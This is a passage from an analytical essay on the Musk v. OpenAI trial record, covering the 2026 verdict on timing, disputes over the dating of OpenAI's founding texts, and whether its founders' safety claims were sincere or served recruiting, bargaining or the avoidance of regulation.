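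The trial added many more documents to the record in April and May 2026. The U.S. District Court's *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (2026) limited each side to the documents on its exhibit list, so the exhibits are those that two teams of lawyers thought would help them win. This is better than a selection by one side, because each had reason to produce what the other had left out. But the case was about money and control, so neither side had much reason to produce, say, the researchers' discussions of which safety problems to work on.

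In March 2026 the judge also barred the jury from seeing OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, which sets the conditions for the 2025 restructuring (U.S. District Court, 2026). Nobody from the attorney general's office was due to testify, so the lawyers could not have cross-examined anyone about it.

The exhibits are a useful check on the parties' own accounts. In its December 2024 timeline, OpenAI wrote that in the autumn of 2017 Musk "demanded majority equity, absolute control, and to be CEO". In one exhibit, Jared Birchall, who managed Musk's money, emailed him a table of shares that Birchall said "Ilya and Greg are proposing". The table gave Musk 51.20% and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11.01% each. Both accounts may be true, because Sutskever and Brockman could have been offering what Musk had already demanded. But a reader of OpenAI's timeline would not guess that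 two of Musk's co-founders had proposed a majority stake for him.

A genuine email can also contain false claims. In July 2018 Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and advised him on OpenAI, passed on a rumour that some DeepMind staff met in a London coffee shop, without their phones, to talk away from Hassabis. She had heard it from Altman and another friend. The email proves that the rumour reached Musk, but not that it was true. Nando de Freitas, a researcher who had reported directly to Hassabis, called most of what the emails said about DeepMind "absolute rubbish", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024). He was defending his old colleagues, but unlike the people writing the emails, he had worked at DeepMind.

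### A verdict about timing

Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped them. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that he had sued too late. Goldman (2026) points out in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that they did not rule on the merits of his complaint. Because they found the claims out of time, the jurors followed the verdict form's instruction to skip the questions about what OpenAI had done, and answered only two of the eight questions.

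The jury never reached the question of whether OpenAI and its leaders breached the trust, although MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026), a notice from a specialist legal news service, describes the verdict as a finding that they "did not breach" it.

The deadlines for Musk's claims ranged from August 2021 to August 2022, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). It cannot have helped Musk that he wrote on social media in September 2020 that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft", and texted Altman a few weeks later that OpenAI should "at least change the name".

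The jury was only advisory, so the decision belonged to the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. She accepted the verdict at once and said there was so much evidence for it that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". The Decoder (2026) reported that Musk called the result a matter of dates and announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. An appeal will be difficult because the jury's finding was about facts, and appeals courts are reluctant to overturn factual findings. But the jury's verdict may itself carry little weight there. Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) quotes Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, as saying that advisory verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court.

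There is no sign that Musk's appeal has begun. The trial dealt with only some of his claims, so he needed the judge to enter a separate final judgment on them before he could appeal. He asked for one on 19 May. Mondaq's legal commentary *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* reports that, as of 10 August, she had not entered it and he had not filed a notice of appeal. On 26 November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that he had said he would appeal. Summer headlines about Musk and the Ninth Circuit refer to a different case, in which his company xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

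More documents may come out. The Oakland case still includes antitrust claims by Musk and counterclaims by OpenAI, though a settlement could end it first. NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator* reports that the judge appointed a retired judge to help the two sides settle. A separate antitrust trial between Musk's companies and OpenAI is due to start in Texas on 15 March 2027.

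No court has decided what OpenAI's founders promised or whether they broke their promises, so anyone who wants to know has to work from the documents. Three small puzzles show how much the documents can prove.

### When did OpenAI begin?

Altman proposed the laboratory that became OpenAI to Musk on 25 May 2015, and on 24 June Musk answered "Agree on all" to a plan that covered its mission, size, pay and governance. The June exchange was an exhibit at the trial, so the evidence for it does not depend on a copy that OpenAI chose to post. These dates do not fit Mallaby's account, in which Musk used the August 2015 meeting of DeepMind's safety board, held at SpaceX, to found OpenAI.

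The meeting could still have influenced OpenAI, because much remained undecided in August. Altman was still asking Musk about money in October, and in November they were still arguing about the legal form and the name. Musk suggested "Freemind", which he meant as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". What he heard at SpaceX may have made him more determined, or given him a better idea of how far ahead DeepMind was. No published email from August shows whether it did.

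Mallaby's version probably reflects how things looked to Hassabis, who invited Musk to the meeting, heard about OpenAI later, and would naturally have connected the two. Mallaby could have picked up that mistake from interviews with him without anyone being dishonest.

The emails suggest that Musk had agreed to help found a competitor two months before he heard DeepMind's plans as an overseer. This does not help his reputation, since in Mallaby's account he was moved to compete by hearing those plans. It is not known whether he told Hassabis about the agreement. The emails don't show that Reid Hoffman, who was also at the meeting and later backed OpenAI, had made a similar commitment beforehand, so the charge that both men double-crossed Hassabis is better supported against Musk.

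Fortune (2026) describes Musk's own story as attributing everything to Page's insult. If the insult dates from Musk's birthday party in June 2015, it came after Altman's emailed proposal of 25 May. That email is only the earliest proposal that survives. Altman opened it by saying he had been "thinking a lot" about the question, and he may have discussed it with Musk or others before he wrote it down.

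### Two texts with old dates

The second puzzle is when OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its founding statement. Conn and MIT Technology Review both copied the statement in December 2015, and both copies include the word. A copy of OpenAI's own page stored in June 2026 has the original date but not the word. The two independent copies are good evidence that the word was there at the launch, so somebody must have removed it between then and June 2026. Only dated archive copies of the page could narrow that period.

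The published emails do not explain who removed the only reference to safety from OpenAI's launch post, or why, so the removal is not evidence of anyone's motive. Someone who quotes the current page as OpenAI's words from 2015 will leave out that reference and may conclude that the founders never mentioned safety. Musk's case included the post as an exhibit dated 11 December 2015, but that date does not establish the original wording, because a printout of the edited page made for the trial would have the same date.

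OpenAI's certificate of incorporation is also easy to misdate. The exhibit listed by The Verge has a filing date of 8 December 2015. It gives the organisation's purpose as ensuring that "artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" and mentions efforts to "safely develop" the technology. The certificate that OpenAI sent to California in 2017 has neither phrase. It says "seek to open source technology" where the exhibit says "seek to distribute it". The exhibit is probably a later, amended certificate that still gives the original filing date. The reference to artificial general intelligence supports this, because OpenAI's founders avoided the term "AGI" in public in 2015.

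The difference between the earlier and later texts matters because Musk's lawsuit was about whether OpenAI had drifted from its founding purpose. OpenAI made a weak promise about open source in the earlier text and none about safety. Someone who read only the later text would conclude that OpenAI never promised to open-source anything and had safety among its purposes from the first day.

### Who warned Musk about openness?

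Demis Hassabis wrote to Musk on 2 January 2016 that giving AI away might be "very dangerous". His name was hidden in the emails released in 2024, but Internal Tech Emails (2026), in *Steve Jobs and hiring*, reproduces the version from the trial with his name on it, and The Verge also names him. The Verge's summary has him doubting that open source would solve the "AI problem", but the email's wording is "safety problem".

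Hassabis congratulated Musk on landing a rocket and wished his family a happy new year before objecting to the interviews Musk and Altman had been giving about open source.

This is some of the best evidence about what Hassabis thought at the time, because he wrote it in private, years before anyone interviewed him for a book. He made a safety argument to the person he most needed to convince. He was also a competitor, and OpenAI's promise of openness was helping it recruit people DeepMind wanted. On the other hand, DeepMind could use anything OpenAI published, so a purely selfish rival might have encouraged OpenAI to publish as much as possible.

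The friendly tone is a little hard to reconcile with Mallaby's account of how furious Hassabis was. Hassabis may have hidden his anger in the hope of changing Musk's mind, or become angrier later as he learned more. Mallaby wrote years afterwards, when Hassabis knew how the rivalry had turned out.

The name also changes how Sutskever's reply looks. Hassabis had asked for counter-arguments, but Sutskever's email to his colleagues conceded much of the point, and Musk agreed with Sutskever. The published chain contains no answer to Hassabis. If they had told him what they told each other, he would have had one less reason to think OpenAI reckless, though he would also have learned that its openness was partly a way to recruit staff.

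### Were they sincerely worried?

A founder's worry is most believable when he gave something up for it. DeepMind's founders made their own sale harder by asking for a safety board. The clearest case at OpenAI is the 2017 quarrel. Zilis met Brockman and Sutskever that August and told Musk that they apparently had one non-negotiable demand, an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would ever have complete control of AGI. They would accept Musk's control for the first two or three years, but wanted a guarantee that it would end after that. Musk replied that this was "very annoying" and that she should encourage them to start a company.

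In September, Musk's co-founders told him they would give up equity and personal control and make themselves easy to fire if he would work with them, but they would not give him a path to permanent control. He was their largest donor and had already stopped his quarterly payments, so refusing him put their funding at further risk. They admitted they had also spent weeks thinking about what their shares would be worth, but they could want money and still refuse it on some terms.

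These emails most clearly show a fear of who would control AI, and contain much less about accidents. In December 2016 Musk told colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that making OpenAI a non-profit might have been "the wrong move" because its "sense of urgency is not as high". In February 2018 Zilis wrote to him that a good future was very unlikely unless someone slowed Hassabis down. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) concludes that Altman and Musk founded OpenAI largely to build AGI before Google and Hassabis did.

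Musk complained that OpenAI lacked urgency, which someone who mainly feared accidents would not usually do. He could answer that hurrying was safer than letting a careless competitor win. But OpenAI also spent little on safety. Its 2016 tax return reported 52 employees and listed building a safety team among the year's achievements. Sebastian Farquhar estimated that OpenAI had at most one and a half full-time safety researchers at the end of that year.

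It is hard to distinguish a fear that somebody else will dominate AI from a wish to dominate it oneself. One test is whether the person accepts limits on his own power. Musk did badly on this test in 2017, and the judge remarked during the trial that many people might not want to put humanity's future in his hands. Brockman and Sutskever did better. Altman was fairly candid about his mixed motives in August 2018, when he told Musk that he would probably take no equity in the new company because he liked being "completely unconflicted", but that he might want some if OpenAI built something valuable that was not AGI.

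### Safety claims as a way to hire and bargain

The founders clearly used their principles to recruit. Musk told Altman that the whole point of the launch statement was to attract talent, and Sutskever defended publishing in the near term as a way to recruit.

Economists have found that this sort of appeal can work. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Scott Stern compared job offers made to the same biologists and found that employers who let them publish tended to offer less money. Vanessa Burbano's *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (2016) reports experiments in online job markets, in which people asked for lower pay after reading about an employer's good works. Neither study is about AI, and OpenAI's recruits were choosing among much larger offers than most biologists receive, but both studies support the idea that a reputation for principle saves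 an employer money.

OpenAI's principles also brought in donations and equipment. In September 2017 Zilis told Musk that, according to Altman, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy was "irked" by the plan for a for-profit company and had potentially offered more money if OpenAI stayed a non-profit. This is second-hand, but it suggests Altman had a financial reason for the enthusiasm he expressed about the non-profit that month. In April 2016 Musk asked the head of Nvidia for an early unit of a scarce new supercomputer, describing OpenAI as a non-profit "with the goal of developing safe AGI", and OpenAI received one of the first.

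DeepMind's founders could have used safety as a respectable reason to ask for independence from Google, even if independence was all they cared about. The board they asked for would have limited Google's power over their technology, and their later proposals would have given them more control of the company.

This evidence shows that the claims were useful, but they could also have been true. Recruiting with false claims would have been risky, because the researchers OpenAI hired were unusually well placed to see whether it meant what it said and could easily get jobs elsewhere. However, they could judge only what OpenAI was doing at the time. Someone who joined in 2016 could check that it published its papers, but not what it would do once it had something worth billions of dollars.

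### Safety claims as a way to avoid regulation

The third reading comes from critics of "ethics washing", where companies talk about ethics so that governments won't regulate them. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, made this criticism in *Ethics Washing Made in Europe* (2019) after serving on the European Union's expert group on AI. The group had asked him to help draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. He describes how industry members and others pressed to remove that phrase, and the published guidelines listed "critical concerns" instead. He thought companies were encouraging ethical debate to delay real laws.

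Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked in an AI ethics group at MIT, argued in *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019) that technology companies had promoted the whole subject of AI ethics to avoid legally enforceable limits. He counted the Partnership on AI as part of that effort. The Partnership fits the description fairly well, since its members were large companies with lobbyists, and they publicly adopted tenets that were too soft to enforce.

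The theory fits the founding promises of DeepMind and OpenAI much less well. No government was close to regulating advanced AI in 2014 or 2015, so there was little regulation to forestall. DeepMind's agreement with Google was secret, so it could do little to reassure regulators. Altman privately told Musk that OpenAI would "aggressively support all regulation", and he was preparing a public letter in favour of it. He is unlikely to have told Musk this if he wanted to keep governments away.

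He wanted to release the letter only once the laboratory was running, which would have let him propose rules as the head of an organisation that had to follow them. This leaves room to suspect that he hoped to write the rules himself, even if he supported regulation in general. OpenAI's launch statement did not mention regulation.

An exchange from May 2016 suggests that Google, at least, saw openness as a political matter. Brockman told Musk that Google's policy staff wanted to speak to him, apparently because they feared OpenAI would "build a public narrative" that closed-source AI was wrong. That could have put pressure on Google to share its technology. Brockman planned to tell them that OpenAI had no objection to people keeping things proprietary, and might earn revenue itself one day. So OpenAI had a chance to use its principles against a competitor and was not interested, which counts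 against the idea that it was pursuing a clever political strategy.

In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), the legal scholar Elettra Bietti argued that companies misuse ethics when they use it as decoration, and that critics who dismiss all talk of ethics as public relations make the same mistake, because they too treat it as nothing more than a tool. Her point also applies to safety, since the merit of Russell's argument about badly specified objectives doesn't depend on whether a company has quoted it to a recruit.

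Ben Wagner's *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018) judges ethical commitments by what a company has set up rather than by its motives. His criteria for taking a commitment seriously include early involvement of outsiders, independent oversight, openness about how decisions are made, and a clear statement of what happens when the commitment conflicts with the law. DeepMind's safety board had outside members at first, but it kept their names and its powers secret. OpenAI's bylaws were public but gave outsiders no power over its directors.
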